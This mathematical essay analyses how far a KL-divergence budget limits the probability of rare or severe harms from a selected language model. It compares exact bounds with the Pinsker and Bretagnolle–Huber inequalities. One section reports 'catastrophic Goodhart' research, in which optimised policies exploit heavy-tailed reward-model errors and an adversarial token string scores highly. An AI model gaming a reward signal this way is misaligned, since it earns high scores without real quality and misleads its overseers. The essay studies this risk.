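| Budget B | B/log(1/p) | Exact q* | Quadratic bound | (B + log 2)/log(1/p) |
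|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 9.5% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| 6.215 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 72.4% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 77.4% |

When the budget is zero, Q must equal P, yet the older bound still allows a 5 per cent chance of harm. Issa and colleagues prove that their bound can be smaller than the older one by an arbitrarily large factor. At zero budget that factor is about log(1/p)/(4 log 2), which is five in this case. Their bound is still ten thousand times too high there, so for budgets below a few tenths of a nat it is better to solve for q* numerically.

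### Why a rare branch costs so little

The proofs show that the logarithm appears but don't fully explain why. It appears because KL divergence is an average of log ratios, and an average only weakly constrains its largest terms.

Markov's inequality makes this precise. If a quantity is never negative and has average m, it exceeds k with probability at most m/k. The log ratio log(Q(x)/P(x)) has an average of at most B under Q, but it can be negative, so the inequality needs a small correction. Take any set of outputs with total probability w under Q. By the log-sum inequality, the set contributes at least w log w to the divergence, and w log w is never below −1/e, about −0.37. The outputs with log ratios of k or less can therefore offset the others by at most 0.37 nats, which gives

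Q( log ratio > k ) ≤ (B + 1/e) / k.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, prove this in bits, with the correction rounded up to 0.54.

With a budget of 2 nats, at most 34 per cent of the selected system's outputs can be more than a thousand times likelier than under the base. At most 17 per cent can be more than a million times likelier, and at most 8.6 per cent more than a trillion times likelier. Going from a million to a trillion only halves the bound, because the logarithm of a trillion is only twice that of a million.

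To get from here to harm, sort the harmful outputs by their ratios. Those with a ratio of at most e^k have total probability at most e^k p under Q, and the others have at most (B + 1/e)/k. So for every positive k,

Q(H) ≤ e^k p + (B + 1/e)/k.

The base rate p appears only in the first term. A rarer harm allows a larger k before that term matters, but k can grow only to about log(1/p), and the second term shrinks only as 1/k. In the running example, the best k is close to 10 and gives a bound of 26 per cent. That is worse than the 19.5 per cent from the closed form, but the argument shows that a KL budget doesn't prevent a small part of the output distribution from having very large ratios.

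Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out an extreme case with a real language model. They searched for token strings that would score highly with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2-chat, or a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸². If a system takes a branch with probability α, and the branch's output has a much smaller base probability π, the divergence is roughly α log(α/π). A system that behaves like Llama 2-chat 99 per cent of the time and prints this string the other 1 per cent therefore has a divergence of roughly 13.35 nats.

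Kwa and colleagues used this to show that the string would raise an optimiser's average reward by only two or three hundredths of a point. But somebody worried about harm would care that the 20-nat budget Cohen and colleagues used would let an output appear in one conversation in a hundred even if the base model would never produce it in the lifetime of the universe.

### What it takes to keep harm low

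Suppose a developer has settled on a budget B and wants to know how safe the base must be for harm to stay at or below some level q. Solving the binary KL for p, and dropping the negligible middle piece, gives

p ≈ exp( −(B + h(q)) / q ).

With a budget of 1 nat, keeping the probability of harm to 1 per cent requires a base rate p no higher than about 10⁻⁴⁶, and keeping it to 0.1 per cent requires about 10⁻⁴³⁸. Doubling the budget roughly squares the required rate, so 2 nats and 1 per cent need about 10⁻⁸⁹. The closed-form bound is loose at low levels of harm, so it would require an even lower rate, about 10⁻⁷⁴ in the first case. Nobody could confirm rates this low by testing, and the actual rate may be higher for a language model that gives some probability to every string.

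The developer can instead take the base rate as given and ask how large the budget may be. At p = 10⁻⁶ the answers are:

| Highest acceptable harm | Largest budget, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 0.082 |
| 0.1% | 0.0059 |
| 0.01% | 0.00036 |

Lowering the target probability of harm tenfold cuts the KL budget by a factor of somewhat more than ten. Making the base model a million times safer, from p = 10⁻⁶ to p = 10⁻¹², raises the budget for a target of 0.1 per cent only from 0.0059 to 0.020 nats.

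Few useful changes to a model fit within such budgets. Best-of-2 sampling is about the mildest form of selection, but its divergence can reach nearly 0.193 nats, more than thirty times the budget that keeps the probability of harm to 0.1 per cent when p = 10⁻⁶. Yet best-of-2 can at most double the probability of harm, so a developer who relied only on the KL figure would have to reject a procedure that is plainly safe in this respect.

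### Budgets smaller than the base rate

For very small budgets the logarithm gives way to a square root. Near q = p the binary KL is approximately a parabola,

d(q‖p) ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)),

because both its value and its slope are zero at p and its second derivative there is 1/(p(1 − p)). If B is far below p, this gives

q* ≈ p + √( 2p(1 − p)B ).

For a base rate of 1 per cent and a budget of 0.0001 nats, the permitted harm is 1.14 per cent, or about 14 per cent above the base rate. The relative increase is about the same for a base rate of one in a million and a budget of 10⁻⁸ nats. When the budget is this small relative to the base rate, harm stays close to the base rate, as people tend to imagine a KL limit guarantees.

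The regime ends when the budget reaches the size of p. As long as both p and q* are small, the factor r = q*/p satisfies

r log r − r + 1 ≈ B/p.

When B equals p, the solution is r = e, so a budget of a millionth of a nat lets a one-in-a-million harm become 2.7 times as likely. A thousandth of a nat lets it become about 226 times as likely. Budgets in practice run from tenths of a nat to tens of nats, which is well within the logarithmic regime for any harm that is rare under the base.

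### The same weakness in data analysis

Statisticians and computer scientists encountered this problem in adaptive data analysis, where an analyst chooses a hypothesis based on a dataset and then tests it on the same data. A test that would raise a false alarm once in a thousand times on fresh data may do so much more often here. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys attempts to quantify this increase.

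This problem has the same form as the harm problem. Let Q be the joint distribution of the dataset and the hypothesis the analyst picks from it. Let P be the distribution of the same pair with a fresh dataset swapped in, so the two are independent. D(Q‖P) is then the mutual information between the data and the choice, which measures how much the choice reveals about the data on average. The harm event is a false discovery, in which the test rejects a true hypothesis of "no effect". Its base rate is the test's significance level.

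Suppose the choice reveals one bit, and the analyst wants false discoveries at most 5 per cent of the time. The bound in bits then requires (1 + 1)/log₂(1/p) ≤ 0.05, so the significance level p must be at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The exact bound allows about one in 56 million, which is still impractical for most experiments. If one bit were instead a cap on the largest log ratio, a level of 2.5 per cent would be enough. Smith calls the guarantees from mutual information "exponentially weaker" than those from measures of this second kind.

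Better proofs have tightened the bound only to a limited extent. An earlier bound by Russo and Zou used the square root of the fraction, so it allowed a false discovery about 10 per cent of the time where the newer bounds allow 1 per cent. Rogers and colleagues express the improvement as a correction to the significance level. For a target false-discovery rate a, the correction was exponentially small in 1/a² under the old bound and is exponentially small in 1/a under the new one.

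The cost shows up most clearly in the amount of data needed for high confidence. Bassily and colleagues consider a learning algorithm whose output reveals at most b bits about its m training examples. They prove that the error on the training data differs from the true error by more than ε with probability less than

(b + 1) / (2mε² − 1).

For a rule fixed in advance, the probability of such a gap falls exponentially with m. The theorem's bound depends on the logarithm of that probability, so the guarantee improves only in proportion to m. With b = 10 and ε = 0.1, a fixed rule needs about 185 examples for 95 per cent confidence and about 380 for 99.9 per cent. The theorem requires about 11,000 and 550,000.

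Bassily and colleagues construct an algorithm that really is this unreliable, so this is not slack in the proof. All the examples in their problem have the label 1. The algorithm has a list of about 2^m/m "trap" sets, each covering at most half of the possible examples. If all m training examples fall inside one of the traps, the algorithm outputs a rule that is right inside that trap and wrong everywhere else. Otherwise it outputs the correct rule.

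The algorithm makes no mistakes on its training data in either case. But with probability at least 1/m it names a trap, and its true error is then at least one half. Naming a trap takes about m bits but happens only about 1/m of the time, so the output reveals a constant number of bits on average, however large m is. For any particular trap, m fresh examples would all land inside it with probability at most 2^−m. A constant budget is therefore enough to raise the probability of an event from at most 2^−m to about 1/m, as the formula B/log(1/p) would suggest.

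This is the same problem as the rare harmful branch, in a setting unrelated to harm. Feldman and Steinke knowingly accept it because their measure of stability, an average KL divergence, is easy to satisfy and adds up simply when an analyst asks many questions of the same data. The measure gives bounds on expected error but no direct high-probability bounds, though they note that known techniques can raise the confidence but complicate the algorithm. They also warn against using the measure to define privacy. Because it averages over the people in a dataset, it doesn't distinguish an algorithm that protects everyone fairly well from one that exposes one person and protects the rest very well. One exposed record hardly affects statistical accuracy, even though it matters a great deal to the person exposed. A rare catastrophe is more like the privacy problem than the accuracy problem.

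### When severity outruns rarity

So far, each harmful output has counted as one unit of harm. If severity varies and has no fixed upper limit, it is a bigger problem that permitted harm falls only with the logarithm of the base rate.

Let T(s) be the probability, under the base, of a harm at least as severe as s. The mixture described earlier can raise that event's probability to at least B/log(1/T(s)) within the budget. The expected harm is then at least

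s · B / log(1/T(s)).

This holds for every s that is severe enough for the fraction to be below 1. If severity grows faster than log(1/T(s)), the expression has no upper limit, however small the budget. Any given level of expected harm can be reached with a budget of a thousandth of a nat, though it requires a more severe event than with a budget of 1 nat.

If the tail of the base distribution falls exponentially, with T(s) = e^(−s), severity grows in proportion to the logarithm of rarity. The expected harm under the base is 1, and a KL budget of 2 nats can raise it to at most 4.5. If instead T(s) = 1/s² for s of 1 or more, harms ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, and the expected harm under the base is 2. With a budget of only 0.01 nats, shifting probability to harms above a million raises the expected harm to at least 362, and shifting it to harms above a billion raises it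 to at least 241,000.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for heavy-tailed distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail T(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) T(t) goes to infinity with t for every positive a. Equivalently, severity grows faster than the logarithm of rarity. For any heavy-tailed base distribution, any target M and any positive ε, they show that some distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the base below ε. The proof raises the probability of values above t to c/t, for some constant c. The mean rises by roughly c or more, while the divergence is about (c/t) log(1/T(t)), which goes to zero as t grows. If the tail is light, a bounded divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the mean returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero.

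Kwa and colleagues study reward rather than harm. They treat a reward model's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true quality is not, some policies can score arbitrarily high with almost no divergence from the base model, while being no better than it. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also argue that when divergence is capped, optimisation tends to make exploits of the reward more extreme rather than more frequent.

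Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly showed no sign of heavy tails in their scores. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings were close to a normal distribution, and so were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring about those two reward models, although light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Training may also settle on a high-scoring policy other than the ones in the theorem, since the optimisation problem has other good solutions.

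The theorem also applies to harm, because it covers any numerical quantity with a heavy tail. The experiments don't, because the distribution of a reward model's scores gives no information about how much damage an output could do. The simplest remedy is to cap the reward, but a developer can't cap the losses that follow from a bad answer. Real losses do have some upper limit, so in practice the expected harm is large rather than infinite. In the example with T(s) = 1/s², even if losses can't exceed a billion, a KL budget of a hundredth of a nat still permits an expected loss of at least 241,000.

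## Pinsker's inequality and what it loses when harm is rare

Pinsker's inequality is the standard link between KL divergence and the probabilities of events. For a harm with base rate p and a budget of B nats, it gives

q ≤ p + √(B/2).

Pinsker's inequality is a poor choice for rare harms, although its formula is short and doesn't require solving an equation. With a KL budget of 1 nat and a base rate of one in a million, it allows a harm probability of up to 71 per cent, while the exact bound allows up to 9.5 per cent.

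### The proof

Fix p and treat the binary KL d(q‖p) as a function of q. Its value and its slope are both zero at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1 − q)). The product q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, so the second derivative is never less than 4. The parabola 2(q − p)² also starts from zero with zero slope, and its second derivative is exactly 4. The binary KL curves upwards at least as fast, so it can never fall below the parabola:

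d(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

Since d(q‖p) ≤ D(Q‖P) ≤ B, q and p differ by at most √(B/2). *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a variant that varies the base rate instead of q and uses the same fact about x(1 − x).

The same argument works for any event H, whether its probability rises or falls, so the total variation distance between P and Q is at most √(B/2). Textbooks usually state the inequality in this form. Pinsker's own version had a worse constant. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L₁ balls* (Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich, 2012) credits the present form to Csiszár and Kullback, who published it in 1967.

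### A limit that ignores the base rate

In Pinsker's inequality, the base rate p appears only as an added term, so once p is small, reducing it further barely changes the bound. The table shows this for a budget of 1 nat.

| Base harm rate p | Exact permitted harm | Exact rise, in percentage points | Pinsker's limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| 25% | 91% | 66 | 96% |
| 10% | 69% | 59 | 81% |
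| 1% | 36% | 35 | 72% |
| 10⁻³ | 22% | 22 | 71% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 9.5 | 71% |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 4.3 | 71% |

Even at p = 0, where any finite budget rules harm out completely, Pinsker's inequality still allows 71 per cent.

Pinsker's inequality also becomes vacuous for every event at a quite small budget, B = 2, where the square root reaches 1. Canonne calls it "totally and utterly useless" beyond that point, and notes that it can't even prove that two distributions with a finite KL divergence have a total variation distance below 1.

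A developer who sets the budget by Pinsker's inequality will make it much smaller than necessary when harm is rare. If a harm starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping it below 1 per cent requires a budget of about 0.0002 nats under Pinsker's inequality. The exact bound allows 0.082 nats, about 400 times as much.

Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare harms because its proof replaces the second derivative 1/(q(1 − q)) with 4, its value at q = 1/2. If the probability of harm starts at one in a million, the second derivative starts at about a million. It is still about 1,000 when the probability reaches one in a thousand, and about 12 when it reaches 9.5 per cent. Because of these larger values, raising the probability of a rare harm takes much more KL divergence than Pinsker's inequality implies.

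### Pairs that come close

The same reasoning shows that Pinsker's inequality is accurate when p and q are both close to one half, because the second derivative is then close to 4. Suppose the base model produces some output half the time and the selected model does so 55 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.005008 nats, for which Pinsker's inequality allows a rise of 5.004 percentage points, and the true rise is 5. The ratio of the bound to the true rise goes to 1 as the budget goes to zero, so the constant in √(B/2) is the best possible. Canonne shows this with a similar pair, in which the selected distribution is the fair coin and the base is slightly biased.

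No pair reaches the limit when the budget is positive, because the second derivative would have to equal 4 everywhere between p and q, and it equals 4 only at one half.

For a given gap g = q − p, the divergence is lowest when the base rate p is slightly below one half, by about g/3. The probability of harm then rises through the region where the second derivative is lowest. Berend and colleagues' expansion gives a divergence of about 2g² + (4/3)g⁴ nats at a base rate of exactly one half. The minimum is about 2g² + (4/9)g⁴ nats, so its excess over Pinsker's 2g² is only a third as large.

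### The exact curve

Finding the largest gap that a given budget allows, over all base rates, is equivalent to finding the smallest KL divergence between two distributions with a given total variation distance. Vajda posed the second problem around 1970. Fedotov, Harremoës and Topsøe solved it in 2003 with a pair of formulas that trace out the curve of smallest divergence against distance. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gave the first explicit expression, although it still contains a minimisation over one variable.

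Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, works in the direction needed here, from the budget to the gap. As with the exact bound, it is enough to consider two outcomes, harm and no harm. It remains to choose p and q so that q − p is as large as possible within the budget. Setting the derivatives to zero gives one solution for each positive number t:

p = 1/t − 1/(e^t − 1),

q = p · t e^t/(e^t − 1),

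B = qt − log( (e^t − 1)/t ).

Here t is the increase in the log-odds of harm. For t = 3.5 the formulas give a base rate of 25.5 per cent, a selected rate of 91.9 per cent and a budget of 0.999 nats. A slightly larger t gives a budget of exactly 1 nat.

| Budget B | Worst base rate | Harm rises to | Largest gap | Pinsker's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.6% | 54.7% | 0.0707 | 0.0707 |
| 0.1 | 42.5% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.224 |
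| 0.5 | 33.0% | 81.6% | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 25.4% | 91.9% | 0.664 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 13.1% | 99.7% | 0.865 | 1.000 |

Pinsker's inequality approximates this curve well up to about 1 nat, where it overstates the largest gap by only 0.043. The 71 per cent it allows for a one-in-a-million harm is therefore too high mainly because the inequality applies the same limit to every event, including harms that are already common. For an event that the base model produces a quarter of the time, an increase close to that limit is possible.

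If a formula without the parameter t is more convenient, Sason (2014), in *Bounds on f-Divergences and Related Distances*, quotes one due to Gilardoni:

B ≥ log( 1/(1 − g) ) − (1 − g) log(1 + g).

At 1 nat, this bound limits the gap to 0.688, roughly midway between Pinsker's limit and the exact limit. Below about 0.65 nats, Pinsker's inequality is tighter.

### Where the base rate drops out

The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which gave the second derivation of the exact bound, also leads to Pinsker's inequality, and on that route it is easy to see the base rate disappear. Subtracting p from the earlier bound gives, for every positive t,

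q − p ≤ B/t + ( log(1 + (e^t − 1)p) − tp )/t.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, shows that the expression in the large brackets is at most t²/8 for every p. The right-hand side is then at most B/t + t/8. This bound is smallest when t = √(8B), where it equals √(B/2).

With a budget of 2 nats, this means t = 4. For a one-in-a-million harm, the expression in brackets is about 0.00005, but Hoeffding's lemma replaces it with 2. Keeping the true value would halve the bound from 100 to 50 per cent, and also changing t to 12.3, the best value for this base rate, would lower it to 17.9 per cent.

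To derive Koolen's curve from the same inequality, one replaces t²/8 with the largest value of the bracket over all base rates for each t, and then minimises over t. This removes the slack in Hoeffding's lemma but still assumes the worst base rate, so for a rare harm the curve is hardly better than Pinsker's inequality.

### Dividing by the larger probability

To do better on rare harms, an inequality has to use p. One refinement keeps more of the second derivative, which is the sum of 1/x and 1/(1 − x) at any point x between p and q. The first part is at least 1/max(p, q) throughout that range. If one drops the second part, the earlier argument gives

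d(q‖p) ≥ (q − p)² / (2 max(p, q)).

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, presents this as the refined Pinsker's inequality, together with a version that keeps both parts. When harm has increased, the larger probability is q, and solving for it gives

q ≤ p + B + √(B² + 2pB).

If the budget is much smaller than the base rate, the right-hand side is close to p + √(2pB), which is correct for a rare event. At p = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of 10⁻⁸ nats, the bound is 1.152 in a million and the exact maximum is 1.145 in a million, while Pinsker's inequality gives about 72 in a million.

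If the budget is much larger than the base rate, as it nearly always is in practice, the bound becomes about 2B, which doesn't depend on p. It improves on Pinsker's √(B/2) only for budgets below 1/8 nat, and it is vacuous from 1/2 nat. Keeping the second part of the derivative raises the second threshold to 1 nat. The refinement fails here because it treats 1/x as 1/q over the whole range from p to q, but most of the divergence needed to make a rare harm more likely comes from values of x far below q. Adding up those contributions correctly produces the logarithm in the exact bound.

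### The best factor for a known base rate

The other refinement keeps the square (q − p)² but lets the number in front of it depend on p. Ordentlich and Weinberger introduced it in *A distribution dependent refinement of Pinsker's inequality*, and Gerchinovitz and colleagues give an elementary proof. For every q,

d(q‖p) ≥ φ(p) (q − p)², where φ(p) = log( (1 − p)/p ) / (1 − 2p).

The formula for φ is 0/0 at p = 1/2, and its limit there is 2, which is Pinsker's constant. At every other base rate φ is larger.

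The proof minimizes the ratio of d(q‖p) to (q − p)² over q. This ratio is half of a weighted average of the second derivative of d(q‖p) in q, taken between p and q, and it is convex in q with a single minimum. Because the second derivative is symmetric about one half, the minimum is at q = 1 − p, the reflection of the base rate p about one half. The ratio there is φ(p), so φ(p) is the largest factor that works for all q.

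Gerchinovitz and colleagues also show that φ(p) is at least log(1/p), which gives the simple form

q ≤ p + √( B / max(2, log(1/p)) ).

This is Pinsker's inequality for base rates above e⁻², about 13.5 per cent. For rarer harms, the logarithmic term determines the bound. The table compares the bounds at p = 10⁻⁶.

| Budget B | Exact | Pinsker | Dividing by 2 max(p, q) | Factor log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
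| 0.001 | 0.023% | 2.2% | 0.20% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% | 20% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | vacuous | 27% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 100% | vacuous | 38% |
| 10 | 76% | vacuous | vacuous | 85% |

At 2 nats the refined bound is 38 per cent, which improves on 100 per cent but is still about twice the exact figure. It stays informative almost up to 13.8 nats, where certain harm becomes possible. For a rare harm, the leading term of the exact bound is B/log(1/p), and the refined bound is roughly the square root of that term. If the leading term is 1 per cent, the refined bound is about 10 per cent. Halving the refined bound therefore means raising the base rate to the fourth power, for instance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹², whereas squaring the base rate is enough to halve the leading term.

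The inequality is weak because it bounds the divergence by a multiple of (q − p)². The same factor has to work for every q, including q = 1 − p, where a one-in-a-million harm has become almost certain, so it is much too small at the lower values of q that matter for most budgets. At a base rate of one in a million, the bound (B + log 2)/log(1/p) is tighter for budgets between about 0.04 and 12 nats, and it is just as easy to compute. Gerchinovitz and colleagues wanted a single inequality that also works for common events. At a base rate of one half, (B + log 2)/log(1/p) is never below 1, while their inequality still gives Pinsker's limit.

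Seldin points out that solving the binary KL numerically always gives a bound at least as tight as any of these relaxations. So when the base rate of a harm is known, it is better to run a few steps of bisection than to use either refinement, unless the bound has to fit into a longer algebraic argument.

### When Pinsker's inequality is still the right tool

A developer may want to limit how far training can shift a behaviour whose base rate nobody has measured. The tightest possible bound is then Koolen's curve, and Pinsker's inequality is within about 0.04 of it for budgets up to 1 nat. Both bounds limit only the change in the behaviour's frequency, since its final frequency also depends on the unknown base rate.

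The inequality is also useful when the question concerns all events at once. Suppose an auditor sees the outputs of one of two systems and may use any test to decide which system produced them. If the test must be right at least 90 per cent of the time for both systems, the probability of some event must differ by at least 0.8 between them. Canonne uses this argument to find how many tosses it takes to tell a fair coin from a biased one. The divergence of n independent tosses is n times that of a single toss, which is 0.0002 nats for a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. By Pinsker's inequality, the auditor therefore needs at least 6,400 tosses. This bound doesn't depend on a base rate, because the auditor can pick the most revealing event.

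Knowing the base distribution helps little with such questions if the distribution is spread over many outputs. Berend and colleagues show that if P has events of every probability between 0 and 1, the largest total variation distance at each budget lies exactly on the curve. A language model nearly meets this condition when its answers are long and varied. If its most likely response has a probability of 2 per cent, some set of responses has a probability between 50 and 51 per cent. The best factor that Ordentlich and Weinberger's method can guarantee for all events is then at most 2.0003, compared with 2 in Pinsker's inequality.

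The bound is tighter when the base model is very predictable. Suppose the model gives the same fixed refusal 95 per cent of the time. Every event then has a probability of at most 5 per cent or at least 95 per cent, and the factor rises to 3.27. With a budget of 1 nat, this limits the total variation distance to 0.55, compared with 0.71 from Pinsker's inequality. The exact limit is 0.51.

Pinsker's inequality loses little when the budget is small and the harm is common. If a base model shows some fault in 30 per cent of its answers and the budget is 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows 37.1 per cent and the exact bound 36.6. At somewhat larger budgets, it is still tighter than its main general-purpose alternative, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) puts the crossover at about 1.6 nats. The work uses Pinsker's inequality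 to measure how much a learning algorithm's output depends on one hidden yes/no variable, because the divergence in that case can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. With three hidden variables the limit is 2.08 nats, and Pinsker's inequality may no longer be the tighter of the two.

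## The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and large budgets

Pinsker's inequality excludes nothing once the budget reaches 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still works there. For a harm with base rate p and a budget of B nats, it gives

q ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−B)).

The square root is below 1 for every finite budget, so the inequality never allows an event to go all the way from impossible to certain. Many authors prefer a simpler and slightly weaker version, the event form:

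1 − q + p ≥ ½ e^(−B).

The event form follows from the square-root form because √(1 − x) is at most 1 − x/2. At a budget of 5 nats, the two limits on q − p differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but at a budget of zero, the event form allows a rise of 50 percentage points while the square-root form allows none.

Neither form helps much with rare harms. For a one-in-a-million harm and a budget of 10 nats, the square-root form allows a harm probability of 99.998 per cent, while the exact bound allows 76 per cent.

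### Why statisticians wanted it

The inequality comes from work on how accurately a probability density can be estimated from n samples. In *Estimation des densités*, Bretagnolle and Huber (1979) took a smooth density and added many small bumps, each pointing either up or down. If the KL divergence between the sample distributions for the two directions of a bump is too small to tell them apart, every estimator must get some of the bumps wrong. For densities with one derivative and a limit on their roughness, the integrated squared error therefore cannot shrink faster than n^(−2/3). They also showed that kernel estimators, a kind of smoothed histogram, achieve this rate. An earlier version (1978), in a volume of seminar proceedings, already had the inequality, but its proof of the main proposition was faulty, and the 1979 paper corrects it.

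The event form bounds the error rates of a test. Suppose an auditor sees one output and must decide whether P or Q produced it. The auditor answers "Q" whenever the output falls in a chosen set, which has probability p under P and q under Q. The auditor is wrong with probability p when P produced the output and with probability 1 − q when Q did. The left-hand side of the event form is the sum of these error rates. With a divergence of 2 nats, the sum is at least 6.8 per cent for any test.

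High confidence requires large divergences. In the earlier example of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time, Pinsker's inequality gave a lower bound of 6,400 tosses for 90 per cent reliability. Bretagnolle–Huber gives a weaker bound of about 5,100. If the auditor may be wrong only once in a million times, Pinsker's bound rises only to 10,000 tosses, and it can never exceed that, however small the permitted error. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound rises to about 62,000. The number of tosses actually needed is about 226,000 by the normal approximation. Canonne uses this argument to prove that the number of tosses must grow with the logarithm of one over the permitted error.

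### The proof

Let V be the total variation distance between P and Q. The sum of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all outputs x is the overlap of the two distributions, and it equals 1 − V. The sum of the larger values is 1 + V, because the two sums add up to 2.

The proof compares both V and the divergence with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC = Σ √( P(x) Q(x) ),

which is 1 when P and Q are the same and 0 when they have no outputs in common.

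Start with the divergence. The coefficient is the average of √(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs drawn from Q, and this square root is the exponential of −½ log(Q(x)/P(x)). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. So

BC ≥ e^(−D(Q‖P)/2), and therefore BC² ≥ e^(−D(Q‖P)).

Now the distance. The product P(x)Q(x) is also the product of the smaller and the larger of the two probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of a sum of such square roots by the product of the two separate sums:

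BC² ≤ (1 − V)(1 + V) = 1 − V².

Combining the two gives e^(−D(Q‖P)) ≤ 1 − V². Since q − p is at most V and D(Q‖P) is at most B, the square-root form q ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−B)) follows.

Bretagnolle and Huber's own proof is shorter and does not use the coefficient. They write P(x)/Q(x) as the product of min(1, P(x)/Q(x)) and max(1, P(x)/Q(x)), which have means 1 − V and 1 + V under Q. Applying Jensen's inequality to the logarithm of each factor gives −D(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 − V) + log(1 + V), which is the same result.

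The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which earlier gave both the exact bound and Pinsker's inequality, also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Canonne first posed this derivation as an open question, and Hao-Chung Cheng sent him the answer, which uses the function f(x) = log min(1, Q(x)/P(x)). This function depends on the likelihood ratio of every output and does not involve any particular harm, whereas the f used for the exact bound only had to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones.

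### No pair of distributions reaches the bound

The bound holds with equality only if both steps of its proof do. Jensen's inequality is an equality only if every output that Q can produce has the same likelihood ratio, which means that Q is P conditioned on some set A. Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only if the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) is the same fraction of the larger at every output. When Q is P conditioned on A, that fraction is P(A) inside A and zero outside it. Both conditions therefore hold only if P(A) = 1, in which case Q equals P and the divergence is zero. At every positive finite budget, the true maximum is therefore below the bound.

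At small budgets, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is loose because its proof uses Jensen's inequality. Suppose the probability of an event rises from 45 to 55 per cent, and the only outcomes are that it happens or doesn't. The distance is then 0.1 and BC² is 0.99, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step holds with equality. The divergence is 0.0201 nats, for which Bretagnolle–Huber gives a maximum distance of 0.141, about √2 times the actual distance. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for this pair, and Canonne shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is never more than √2 times Pinsker's.

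At large budgets the loss is in Cauchy–Schwarz. Condition P on an event whose base probability is e^(−B). The divergence is exactly B, the event becomes certain, and the distance is

V = 1 − e^(−B).

When the budget is large, no pair of distributions has an appreciably larger total variation distance than the pair obtained by conditioning. At 2 nats, conditioning gives a distance of 0.8647, and the largest possible distance is 0.8652, according to the exact curve that Reid and Williamson, and also Koolen, describe. The Bretagnolle–Huber upper bound is 0.930.

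The difference is clearer in the overlap, 1 − V. Two distributions 10 nats apart can have an overlap as small as about one in 22,000, while Bretagnolle–Huber guarantees an overlap of only about one in 44,000. As the budget grows, the guaranteed overlap approaches half the smallest possible overlap, which is equivalent to adding log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the budget.

### Better constants

Gerchinovitz and colleagues recover part of this factor. They replace the ½ in the event form with e^(−1/e), about 0.692:

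1 − q + p ≥ 0.692 e^(−B).

Their proof works with the binary KL. The harmless part, (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), can be negative but is never below −1/e, so −d(q‖p) ≤ q log(p/q) + 1/e. Exponentiating both sides gives e^(−d(q‖p)) ≤ e^(1/e) · e^(q log(p/q)). Because the exponential function is convex, e^(q log(p/q)) is at most q · (p/q) + (1 − q), which is p + 1 − q. Dividing by e^(1/e) then gives e^(−d(q‖p) − 1/e) ≤ p + 1 − q.

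Gerchinovitz and colleagues point out that neither their inequality nor the square-root form is tighter at every budget. Theirs is tighter for budgets above about 0.22 nats and looser below. The exact curve gives just under 0.836 as the largest constant that could replace 0.692 at every budget. A larger constant would fail at a budget of about 0.29 nats, although a constant close to 1 would be correct for large budgets alone.

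Vajda published a tighter inequality in 1970. With g for the total variation distance, it is

B ≥ log( (1 + g)/(1 − g) ) − 2g/(1 + g).

Vajda's inequality guarantees an overlap of about 0.736 e^(−B) at large budgets and agrees with Pinsker's inequality to leading order at small ones. But solving it for g requires the Lambert W function, which inverts x eˣ. *On f-Divergences* (2018) judges the gain too small to justify this when the divergence is large. At 4 nats, Vajda's inequality limits the distance to 0.987, and Bretagnolle–Huber limits it to 0.991.

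Gilardoni's inequality, which was midway between Pinsker's limit and the exact curve at 1 nat, gets the constant right. Bretagnolle–Huber can be rewritten in a similar form,

B ≥ log( 1/(1 − g) ) − log(1 + g),

and Gilardoni's inequality differs only in multiplying the last term by 1 − g.

As g approaches 1, the last term of Bretagnolle–Huber approaches log 2, which accounts for the missing factor of 2. The corresponding term in Gilardoni's inequality goes to zero, so his inequality is always tighter, although it also has no simple solution for g.

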